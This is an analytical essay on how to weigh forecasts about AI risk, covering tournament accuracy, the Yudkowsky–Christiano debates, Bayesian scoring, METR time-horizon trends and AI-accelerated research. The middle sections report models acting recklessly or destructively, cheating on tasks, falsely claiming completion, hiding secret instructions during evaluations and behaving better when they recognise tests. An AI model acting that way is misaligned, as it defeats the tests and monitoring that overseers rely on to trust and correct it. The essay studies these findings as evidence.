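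Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily explain. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have been at about the third percentile of the tournament.

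However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which gave forecasters little chance to show unusual insight. The AI questions gave them more of a chance because outcomes rose faster than the trend, but there were few of these questions.

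### Were the better forecasters more worried?

The tournament also let researchers test directly whether people who forecast the near term well tend to hold a particular view of the long-term danger. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This counts against claims that good forecasters can see that AI is dangerous, or that it isn't. It is weaker evidence that forecasting skill and views on AI risk are unrelated. With 169 people, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.1 in either direction, so a weak link could have gone unnoticed. Luck in the scores would make a link even harder to detect. The scores also mixed AI with subjects such as hydrogen prices, and someone could understand AI very well while knowing nothing about hydrogen.

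On the AI questions alone, the experts, who were more worried on average, did better. But many experts gave extinction a low probability, so the comparison between groups can't show whether the worried experts were the ones who predicted AI progress.

These results weaken one common argument for the sceptics. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2023 study wrote that an argument's failure to persuade people chosen for their good predictions is an "extremely strong signal" that it isn't good enough. The superforecasters' resistance would be stronger evidence if they had predicted AI better than the experts, but they did worse on the outcomes reported so far. Their general record still deserves some respect, particularly since it covers many more questions than these four.

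### Questions due by 2030

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superhuman AI, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this 1% and the experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

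The institute has also set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, announced in *Introducing LEAP*, which surveys the same experts repeatedly. This should show who updates their forecasts sensibly as results arrive, which a single tournament can't do. One reader of the announcement doubted that experts were calibrated well enough for their timing forecasts to be informative, and repeated surveys can eventually test this.

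One of the cruxes from 2023 has arguably resolved early. The question was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or an open problem from either David Hilbert's 1900 list or the Millennium Prize list. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists. As Williams reported, Alpöge found a proof of it with Claude, and independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with proof-checking programs in November 2026. A human mathematician's part in the work need not prevent the result from counting, because the rules require only that a panel judges that prompts to an AI system produced the key pieces of the solution.

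If the panel agrees, this question will favour the sceptics by one bit, because their median probability was 20%, against 10% for the concerned. In the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, the same proof modestly favoured Yudkowsky, the more pessimistic of the two, because he had given it a higher probability. A mathematical breakthrough can evidently favour either side, depending on who made the forecasts.

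Neither camp expected such a proof to change its view of the danger much. The median sceptic said it would leave the risk at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant said 20%, slightly lower than if no such proof appeared. But these were ten-minute answers about an event most participants thought unlikely, and they may feel differently now that it has happened.

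## Should beliefs about superhuman AI show up in predictions about current systems?

The concerned and the sceptics gave similar forecasts for many events before 2030 but disagreed completely about what superhuman AI would do. Some of the concerned find this unsurprising, because their reasons for fearing superhuman AI have little to do with next year's models. If so, someone could have insight into the danger and still predict the next few years no better than anyone else. Critics reply that someone who really understands AI should be able to predict other developments as well as catastrophe.

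### The case for expecting a difference

Christiano took the critics' side while trying to get Yudkowsky to bet. He said the beliefs behind his opinions about AGI also applied to ordinary questions about AI, so he expected to forecast those questions well. He thought it would be an important difference between them if Yudkowsky's opinions about AGI had no connection with any near-term question they disagreed on.

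Christiano was also frustrated by how their arguments tended to go. Yudkowsky would say that AGI would arrive abruptly, and Christiano would answer that this sounded unlike the present world. Yudkowsky would then say that the world had always been full of such surprises, and mention AlphaGo or the transformer. Christiano accepted that the two of them might expect the same things until AGI arrived. But in that case, he wrote, Yudkowsky should not come back in five years and point out "how much the world looked like I said". This modest demand lets people make no predictions about the near future, provided that they don't claim credit for it afterwards.

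Some beliefs about AGI do imply something about the years before it. In a later exchange, another alignment researcher told Christiano that his own belief in a fast takeoff implied nothing about how much money language models would earn. He compared it to the conservation of energy, which nobody doubts just because a physicist can't use it to work out the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Christiano answered that in a fast takeoff, by definition, weaker AI does not transform the world first. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore think that the economic effects of weaker AI will stop growing at some point, perhaps at $1 trillion or $10 trillion a year, and should lose confidence as the effects approach that limit.

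Yudkowsky's beliefs about superhuman AI sometimes led him to make predictions about the years before it arrives. In his 2021 debate with Ngo, he guessed that AGI would kill everyone before companies commercialised self-driving cars. Waymo now sells driverless rides in several American cities, so on an ordinary reading he was wrong, though he may have meant cars that can drive anywhere.

### Ngo's question about deep theories

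Yudkowsky's fear rests partly on expected utility theory. According to this theory, a rational agent scores each possible outcome by how much it wants it, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky thinks that any mind able to solve hard new problems must do roughly this, even if it never does the arithmetic. Ngo asked him what successful predictions people had made with the theory.

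Yudkowsky's first example was the Apollo programme. Human brains evolved for life on the savanna, and the same brains took people to the moon. He also compared his theory with evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. Listeners dismiss that as common sense, he said, although no other theory of the mind specifically predicts it. Expected utility theory likewise predicts that people want some things more than others, and that they will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making money.

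Ngo was not satisfied, saying that people easily overestimate how strongly the known facts support an elegant theory, and that scientists guard against this by making predictions in advance. Yudkowsky thought a good enough reasoner could do without such predictions. He is right in principle, because an observation has the same Bayes factor whether it comes before or after the theory, but people who already know what happened find it hard to judge how probable a theory would have made it.

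Ngo also had a better argument. Yudkowsky had said that a fallible person can draw wrong conclusions from any theory, and Ngo replied that he wanted to check whether Yudkowsky had done so. Expected utility theory might be sound even if Yudkowsky's conclusions about AI did not follow from it. Correct predictions would have been some evidence that they did follow.

Yudkowsky did offer one advance prediction. He said that a large neural network trained until it solves many new problems will tend to value some features of outcomes more than others, estimate how likely various futures are, and use those values and estimates to divide limited resources among its plans. Nobody could test this in 2021. AI agents now carry out long tasks that require planning, which fits the prediction, but a sceptic who expected developers to build useful assistants would have predicted such agents too.

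A reader of the debate proposed a more unusual prediction, about bacteria. A bacterium can often turn one substance into another and back again. If it uses its resources efficiently, a biologist should be able to give every substance in the cell a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. If biologists found an exception, the reader would first look for an unknown benefit to the cell, and would count the exception heavily against the theory only if there was none. Another reader thought this made failure too easy to explain away, but the procedure seems acceptable because the search might not find a benefit. Even a complete success, however, would show only that evolution produces efficient cells, which sceptics about AI risk have no reason to deny.

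Yudkowsky compared his position with thermodynamics. If someone proposed a perpetual motion machine, he would say that nobody can build one, and the debate would end. He admitted that he could not speak about AI with that much confidence. Some of his readers defended the comparison more strongly. They argued that energy is conserved because the laws of physics do not change over time, and that a physicist who understands this doesn't need a new prediction every year to keep believing it. If she sees a heat engine that seems too efficient, she will look for a hidden source of power.

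She is right to do so, but a theory can be certain and still not apply to a new case. Nobody doubts addition, yet a litre of water mixed with a litre of alcohol makes less than two litres. Yudkowsky made this kind of mistake in his debate with Hanson. He told Ngo that his case about self-improving AI had been a correct argument about the wrong subject. Ngo answered that the argument falsely assumed, without saying so, that nothing else would make self-improvement less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed that people should state such assumptions. Ngo thought that the argument from consequentialism to extinction needed the same assumption, and this is a more serious objection than the shortage of novel predictions.

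### Knowing the end but not the path

Defenders of Yudkowsky often say that an outcome can be easier to predict than the events leading up to it. Their favourite example is Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. A beginner who could predict its moves would play as well as it does, but the beginner doesn't need to predict them to know who will win. The standard formula for chess ratings puts a number on this:

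expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(rating gap/400)).

An amateur rated 1,100 who plays a million games against a program rated 3,500 should expect to score about one point.

However, those ratings come from thousands of games with known results. Nobody has a comparable record of contests between humanity and superhuman AI. Chess also has two players, fixed rules and a clear definition of winning. Critics of the analogy ask why humanity and AI would be in a contest at all, why many AI systems would act as a single player, and why an AI's victory would mean killing everyone instead of merely becoming richer than everyone.

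The chess analogy has led to at least one successful prediction. During a forum argument about how large a handicap a human would need against a much better player, one member suggested using the huge collections of online games to make a program superhumanly good at tricking people. Developers later built a program that plays well against humans despite starting without some of its pieces. This supports the idea that skill can make up for a large disadvantage, though only in chess.

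Nobody can say when an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. The same theory gives the atom a 50% chance of decaying in the first minute, which anyone with a large number of such atoms can check. People who can predict an endpoint can usually also make predictions that can be checked sooner. Climate scientists who forecast 2100 also forecast 2040, and an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next month. Someone who knows where AI is heading may be unable to answer most questions about the next few years, but they should probably be able to answer some.

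Leonardo da Vinci may be an exception, because he saw that birds could fly and concluded that people would be able to, centuries before anyone could have forecast the steps. But his argument showed only that human flight was possible. A similar argument makes a good case that superhuman AI is possible and could be dangerous. It gives much less support to the estimate in *The Problem*, a 2025 statement by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not take aggressive action soon.

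The endpoint may also be less predictable than the chess example suggests. Readers commenting on *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, discussed whether wars and economies are too chaotic for any mind to plan reliably. If they are, even a far more intelligent AI might fail to achieve its goals. One reader replied that chaotic systems can be unusually easy to steer, because a small, well-timed push has a large effect. But an AI could steer them this way only if it could keep observing and correcting them, which depends on how much of the world it can already observe and influence.

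### Dangers that appear only above a threshold

People concerned about AI risk have another reason to expect few near-term differences. According to MIRI, many problems in aligning superhuman AI do not naturally appear in weaker systems. An AI that people can easily correct or switch off may obey because that is convenient, whatever its goals are. MIRI compares AI training with human evolution. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to nutritious food and became harmful only once people could invent junk food, so someone studying human diets 50,000 years ago would have seen nothing wrong.

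MIRI does make some predictions about weaker systems. It expects AI to look more goal-directed as it gets better at long tasks, and deception to become a more serious problem as capabilities grow. It also expects the first systems that plot against their evaluators to do it badly, which leads some observers to dismiss the danger too early. As an early sign, it cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to follow secret instructions, and the model kept them secret during evaluations. MIRI gives no probabilities or dates for these predictions, but sceptics can reasonably count it against MIRI if AI doesn't develop in the direction it predicts.

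Two rules of probability limit what either camp can claim from such evidence. An observation that is equally likely on both views has a Bayes factor of 1 and favours neither, however dramatic it looks. If seeing something would make a person more confident, not seeing it must make them less confident, because the probabilities they might hold later must average out to their present one, as with the cruxes for 2030.

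The two changes don't have to be the same size. Suppose Ann gives a claim a 50% chance, and sees a 5% chance of an observation that would raise this to 80%. If the observation doesn't occur, her probability should fall only to

(0.50 − 0.05 × 0.80)/0.95 = 0.484.

She can therefore consistently treat a rare disaster as strong evidence and an ordinary year as weak evidence, but an ordinary year still has to change her beliefs a little.

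To see what a threshold does, let D be the claim that today's training methods would give superhuman AI dangerous goals. Suppose Ann gives D a 50% chance and is waiting to see whether this year's models seriously and systematically deceive their developers. Without any threshold, she thinks such deception has an 80% chance if D is true and 20% if it is false. If she doesn't see it, the Bayes factor is 0.2/0.8, and her probability for D falls to 20%.

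Now suppose Ann thinks that, if D is true, there is a 70% chance that the trouble starts only above the level of this year's models. Below that level, serious deception is no more likely than if D were false. The chance of seeing it if D is true is then

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38.

If she sees no serious deception, the Bayes factor is 0.62/0.80, and D falls from 50% to 44% instead of to 20%. If she does see it, the factor is 0.38/0.20, and D rises to 66% instead of to 80%.

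| Chance, if D is true, that the threshold is still ahead | Probability of D after serious deception | Probability of D after none |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 71% | 38% |
| 70% | 66% | 44% |
| 90% | 57% | 48% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

A threshold weakens the test in both directions. People can ignore good behaviour completely only if they are certain that the threshold is still ahead, and then they have to ignore bad behaviour too. People who say that well-behaved models prove nothing but treat every failure as strong confirmation are using the bottom row of the table for good news and the top row for bad. MIRI cites current models as evidence, so it can't use the bottom row.

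The same calculation explains why people worried about AI risk may talk more about thresholds as good news arrives. After a year without serious deception, Ann's probability that the threshold is still ahead, if D is true, rises from 70% to 90%. This update is correct as long as she also lowers her probability for D, though it can look like an excuse. If models keep becoming more capable and she still sees no deception, she has to place the threshold ever higher or give up on D.

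### What each camp expected of today's models

Few people in either camp published probabilities for how honest or obedient the models of 2025 and 2026 would be, so any comparison of their expectations has to rely on general statements that can be interpreted in many ways.

Critics of MIRI point out that it used to explain the danger from AI with stories like the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a powerful servant carries out an order literally, with disastrous results. Language models turned out to be good at working out what people mean, and they mostly act accordingly. The critics call this a surprise for MIRI. One defender replied that ChatGPT could refute a claim about self-improving superhuman AI only if it showed how such an AI would be built.

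MIRI now says that developers' training changes how models behave on the surface without giving them the right goals underneath. MIRI should therefore also expect most models to seem obedient. The models' helpfulness is still probably slight evidence for the sceptics, because the older stories gave readers no reason to expect it. The strength of that evidence depends on what MIRI would have predicted in, say, 2015, and nobody can now find that out by asking.

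The models' failures are also open to both interpretations. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model knew it was breaking the rules. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes similar behaviour in an earlier version. Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the earlier version was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means rather than pursuing an unrelated hidden goal. A sceptic could find that reassuring, but Transformer saw it as exactly the kind of failure that alignment researchers had worried about for decades, because a much more powerful system that solves problems this way could do enormous harm without any hidden goal. Without earlier forecasts from both camps, there is no way to tell which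 camp should have been more surprised by this behaviour.

The direction of change may be more informative, because MIRI predicted that problems such as deception would get worse. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task, although its overall behaviour was slightly worse than that of Opus 5, another recent model. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If models are becoming more honest as they become more capable, that is evidence against MIRI's prediction. But models can now often detect when someone is testing them, so the improvement may not be real.

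### When a model recognises a test

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before companies release them. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow people to catch a misbehaving model are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than the institute expected. Misbehaviour is also harder to catch when a model recognises a test, because it may behave differently there than in ordinary use.

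The LessWrong user peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two of Anthropic's models a task that offered an obvious chance to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 had seemed almost perfectly honest on most of peralice's other tests, but it exploited a flaw in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls the results very tentative, but they suggest that part of the model's apparent honesty came from recognising traps.

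Anthropic has found signs of this too. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema complains, Anthropic did not say whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of better training or greater test-awareness. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test-awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

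A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an obedient model passes a safety test 95% of the time. A disobedient model passes 50% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, and 95% of the time if it does. If disobedient models never recognise tests, a pass favours obedience by 0.95/0.50, or 1.9 to 1. If they recognise 80% of tests, they pass with probability

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.86,

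and a pass favours obedience by only 1.1 to 1. A failure still favours disobedience by 0.14/0.05, or 2.8 to 1. With test-aware models, good results therefore tell us very little, while bad results remain fairly strong evidence.

This gives people who worry about AI risk a good reason to discount a model's good behaviour, but not to treat it as a sign of danger. Passing a test would be evidence that a model is disobedient only if disobedient models passed more often than obedient ones, and failing would then be evidence that it is obedient.

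In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. They advise against excusing the behaviour because the model thought nobody real would be affected, partly because they found that models gave invalid justifications for concluding that they were in a simulation.

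Test-awareness does not always make models look better, however. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. This may explain the large effect of peralice's added line, which told the model that the benchmark measured behaviour. The two experiments also used different models, so Fable 5.2 may be more sensitive to such hints.

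OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats test-awareness as part of a wider question, whether test results carry over to real use, and describes monitoring models during training and deployment as well as testing them. The two camps could also disagree in advance about the gap between tests and real use. If models are obedient only when it is convenient, as MIRI fears, they should behave better when they think people are checking, and the gap should grow as they get better at recognising tests. Peralice's result for Fable 5.2 fits that pattern, but Hsu and Arnesen found a gap in the opposite direction in all six models they studied.

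## Does demanding testable predictions favour the view that AI progress is continuous?

People who expect discontinuous progress can complain that the demand for near-term predictions favours those who expect continuous progress, even though it applies to everyone. In a 2021 comment, Yudkowsky described his own view as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply" and Christiano's as smooth growth that eventually "ends the world smoothly". Both men forecast the near future by extending trends. If progress stays on trend for a few years, onlookers will probably credit Christiano, because his view sounds more like a continuing trend, even though Yudkowsky made the same near-term forecast.

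Strictly, neither forecaster gains credit from an outcome to which both gave the same probability, so in that case the complaint is only about careless onlookers. It is more serious if one forecaster gives jumps a higher probability every year than the other does.

### What a quiet year is worth

Suppose Ann expects continuous progress and gives a large jump in AI a 2% chance each year, while Bob gives it 10%. A year without a jump favours Ann by about 1.09 to 1 (0.98/0.90), while a year with one favours Bob by 5 to 1 (0.10/0.02).

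| Record | Chance if Ann is right | Chance if Bob is right | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 quiet years | 90% | 59% | 1.5 to 1 for Ann |
| 10 quiet years | 82% | 35% | 2.3 to 1 for Ann |
| 20 quiet years | 67% | 12% | 5.5 to 1 for Ann |
| 4 quiet years, then a jump | 1.8% | 6.6% | 3.6 to 1 for Bob |

Ann wins nearly every year, but that doesn't make the scoring unfair. If Bob's 10% is right, he loses a little in nine years out of ten and gains a lot in the tenth, so his average gain on the log scale is

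0.1 × ln 5 − 0.9 × ln 1.089 = 0.084 a year.

The test is fair, but at that rate the evidence would take about 36 years to favour Bob by 20 to 1. If Ann's 2% is right, it would take about 58 years to favour her as strongly.

### When the jump ends the scoring

This assumes that people will still be around to score the predictions after a jump in AI progress. When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed a bet on whether world output would grow by 10% in a year before AI caused a catastrophe, Christiano immediately told Yudkowsky, "You don't get to win until doom", since Yudkowsky would be betting that the catastrophe would come first.

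If the jump Bob expects would kill everyone, people can only score his forecasts for years without a jump. Bob would then get the best log score by saying that a jump is impossible, whatever he believes. The log score rewards honesty only if people can apply it to every outcome.

Every surviving record will therefore favour Ann. If Bob is right, humanity still has a 12% chance of surviving 20 years, and the survivors will see twenty wins for Ann and none for Bob. Anyone who judges forecasters by counting wins will be badly misled. Using Bayes factors would mislead them less, because a 20–0 record favours Ann by only 5.5 to 1.

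Survivors seem able to treat their survival as some evidence, although some people argue that they can't because nobody could have observed the alternative. Suppose a man plays Russian roulette five times with a six-chamber revolver, spinning the cylinder each time. If it held one bullet, he had only a 40% chance of surviving, so his survival favours an empty gun by 2.5 to 1. Bob should likewise accept that five quiet years favour Ann by 1.5 to 1. But he needn't be impressed that she has never lost, because nobody could have survived to record a loss.

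The problem is smaller if some time passes between the jump in AI progress and the end of the world. Yudkowsky saw "some tiny utility" in Christiano declaring him right six months before the end. Christiano said he cared a lot about those six months, but he expected the truth to be clearer by then with or without a bet. Yudkowsky was more doubtful that other people would notice.

### Questions about things people already measure

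The choice of questions can also favour continuity. A forecasting question needs a measurable answer, which is easiest to get by asking about something people have measured for years. Such quantities tend to have trends, which may help explain why a simple trend rule did so well in the 2022 tournament. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody could forecast the benchmark scores of AIs in 2027 or 2035, because benchmarks hard enough to challenge those AIs did not exist yet. If AI suddenly becomes good at something nobody has measured, the jump will not appear in any recorded trend.

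Yudkowsky told Christiano that the technology that ends the world might at first show no big jump on existing tasks, and instead work on less popular tasks where it improved much faster with scale. Christiano made a similar point about the transformer. He thought it had caused no great jump in the graphs partly because it arrived before researchers began testing models on the tasks where it helps a lot.

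Whether progress looks continuous can depend as much on the scale as on the task. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps in the way that the Celsius scale does for temperature. One of Lewis's examples is making scientific breakthroughs, where any success at all would transform the world and a higher success rate would matter much less. Benchmark scores can therefore rise steadily while AI's abilities leap, or jump when those abilities have barely changed.

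Yudkowsky had raised the same difficulty in 2021, when he asked what the vertical axis on a graph of AI progress would be. Christiano suggested measuring how fast the computing power needed for a given task falls. Yudkowsky thought that would be "cool" to know but not obviously relevant to anything important.

Selection can also exaggerate jumps. BIG-bench was a set of about 200 language tasks from many contributors. Early results suggested that on some of them, models went from near zero to almost human performance as they grew. One forum reader pointed out that contributors would submit tasks that small models couldn't do and large models were starting to manage, which makes a steep rise likely. People who believe in jumps also look for them, as Yudkowsky did with EfficientZero.

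### Christiano's reply

Christiano argues that people who expect surprises should give them more probability, and the same argument applies to trends. He could keep naming trends, and anyone who expects jumps should give each trend a lower chance of staying smooth than he does.

Suppose Ann and Bob choose 20 trends. Ann gives each a 5% chance of breaking within two years, and Bob gives each 15%. If the trends are independent and one breaks, the result favours Ann by

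(0.95/0.85)¹⁹ × (0.05/0.15) = 2.8 to 1.

If three trends break, the result favours Bob by about 4 to 1. None of these breaks would end the world, so Ann and Bob can score them all. Ann could gain as much evidence in two years as she would from twelve quiet years in the earlier example. Trends in AI often depend on each other, so the real evidence would be weaker, but it would still arrive much sooner.

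Yudkowsky answered that Christiano's trends were the wrong ones. Language models improved smoothly at predicting text as they grew, but GPT-3 surprised many people by doing new tasks from instructions in the prompt. Yudkowsky compared the argument to a shell game, in which AI's visible abilities jump, somebody points to a different line that stayed smooth, and everyone concludes that AGI will arrive smoothly too. Christiano replied that he would gladly forecast revenue, jobs or benchmark scores, and that Yudkowsky should propose something else if he thought none of these mattered.

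Christiano has the stronger case in this exchange under the rules of forecasting. A forecaster can reasonably object that an opponent's questions miss the point, but listeners have nothing to check if the forecaster offers no other questions. Yudkowsky was probably right, though, that the important milestones are hard to describe before anyone has reached them.

Christiano and Yudkowsky's discussion of Codex, OpenAI's 2021 coding assistant, shows what happens when only one side makes a narrow forecast. Christiano suggested that its value might start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky felt he would have no right to be very surprised by five years of stagnation or by a massive leap within two. He might have bet on "literally anything else" against a specific forecast of Christiano's, but Christiano doubted that a failure would surprise him more than it would surprise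 Yudkowsky. Because Yudkowsky spread his probability so widely, he would lose a little credit if the boring outcome happened and gain if almost anything else did.

### Views that risk little

Some readers of the exchange thought Yudkowsky was making his theory impossible to refute. A fairer criticism is that a view that makes few risky predictions should gain little credibility from them. If he expects the same as his rivals for every year before the end, his confidence has to rest on his arguments alone.

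The philosopher David Thorstad worries more broadly that when evidence weakens the case for an existential danger that researchers can study, people move on to dangers that are harder to examine. A jump in AI capabilities that leaves no trace until it happens would be about as hard to examine as any danger could be.

Such a danger might still be real, and the charge of retreating only partly fits Yudkowsky. He was already arguing for a sudden jump in his 2008 debate with Hanson, long before today's AI trends existed. But he has also cited AlphaGo and GPT-3 as signs that the world is full of jumps. If those events support his view, years without them must count slightly against it. The charge would better fit someone who predicted many visible jumps, saw few, and now says that only the final jump matters.

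### A trend that bent

Much of the recent argument about continuity concerns METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the original data showed the longest horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found it doubling about every 3.6 months, which means growth had sped up from about 3.3 times a year to about 10 times.

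Supporters of continuity can call this an acceleration rather than a jump, because it happened over 20 months and many releases. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Doubling every seven months, as in the old trend, would have taken them to about 7 hours by November 2026, but the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Although the two figures come from different sets of tasks, they suggest that AI was roughly a year ahead of the old trend.

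Even so, people who relied on the trend underestimated progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports a forecast from early 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. Within weeks METR estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, compared with about 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier. *METR Time Horizons*, another post from early 2026, noted growth of about tenfold a year but predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which had not happened by November.

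Yudkowsky told Christiano that, whatever happened, somebody would be able to look back over the history and "nod wisely" at the earlier systems that led up to it. When the seven-month line failed, people drew a steeper one, and progress still looked smooth. If supporters of the continuous view may choose the line afterwards, no result can count against their view.

The steeper slope is probably real. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because one plausible kind of error could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also distort the doubling time.

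It is less clear whether the slope describes AI progress in general. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and Naam found that the gap was growing.

METR also tested work that needs judgement by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. That result gives forecasters no trend to extrapolate. If next year's models design good evaluations, people who expect sudden progress will call it a jump, and people who expect continuous progress will say that the ability had been growing where nobody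 could measure it.

Google's evidence seems to show even smoother progress. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of the company's AI research and development. Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. Christiano explains AlphaGo similarly, as the result of a large laboratory taking over a problem that individual programmers had worked on.

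A steady index is only weak evidence for either view over the other, because both predicted it. If Ann gave a steady year a 95% chance and Bob gave it 90%, the result favours her view by less than 1.06 to 1.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Many people who expect a jump say the dispute was always about AI that can automate its own research, and that they made no strong predictions about the years before that. One of them admitted in a forum discussion that progress so far had been slightly smoother than expected, but would still have bet at 2 to 1 against Christiano's forecast that the world economy would double over four years before it doubled in one.

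Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it keeps growing, so a tiny change in the material can make an enormous difference. Enrico Fermi's team, who built the first working reactor in 1942, measured neutron activity as they added layers and predicted when the reaction would sustain itself. The comparison supports a sharp threshold, but it also suggests that people can predict one by measuring the right quantity. For AI, that quantity is probably how much AI speeds up AI research.

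METR spent 11 weeks trying to measure this at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check why METR's finding differs so much from Google's.

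If the estimate is roughly right, it resembles a prediction Christiano made in 2021. He expected AI to automate AI research gradually, and at some point to make people and AI together twice as good at improving AI. When he mentioned AI doing all of the research, Yudkowsky answered that this sounded like something that would happen only after the end of the world. Partial automation is consistent with that answer, and Christiano meant a doubling across the whole field, not at one company. Still, Christiano's account described this stage, which Yudkowsky's barely addressed.

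But continuous progress of this kind might not look continuous for long. Christiano suggested that after the first doubling in research speed, the next might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, the whole infinite series would fit into one year:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months.

In practice something would stop the series, but a forecaster who asked one question a year could easily mistake this smooth acceleration for a jump. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that a naive extrapolation from METR's assessment puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI without human help, less than a year away.

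In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to fully automate AI research much sooner than he did before, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. Continued acceleration depends on better models doing more research, which in turn produces better models. A twofold speed-up counts against the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power will hold researchers back, but Davidson thinks the shortage could still matter later.

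Economic growth could provide evidence for Yudkowsky's view before any catastrophe. Christiano wrote that extremely powerful AI would emerge in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening", but world economic growth was still ordinary in 2026. Some people think it is too early to count this against him, because the rapid rise he described hasn't started. Others think it has started and must be the fast kind, because growth is still ordinary. If AI comes to do nearly all AI research while the economy is still growing at its usual rate, that would count heavily against Christiano's forecast.

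## How do claims of having been right compare with predictions on record?

Most people who argue about AI have few predictions on record. To show that they understand the subject, they usually point to something they once said and claim they were right. Such claims are hard to check, even for the people who make them, because anyone who knows what happened struggles to remember how uncertain it looked beforehand.

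### Hindsight bias

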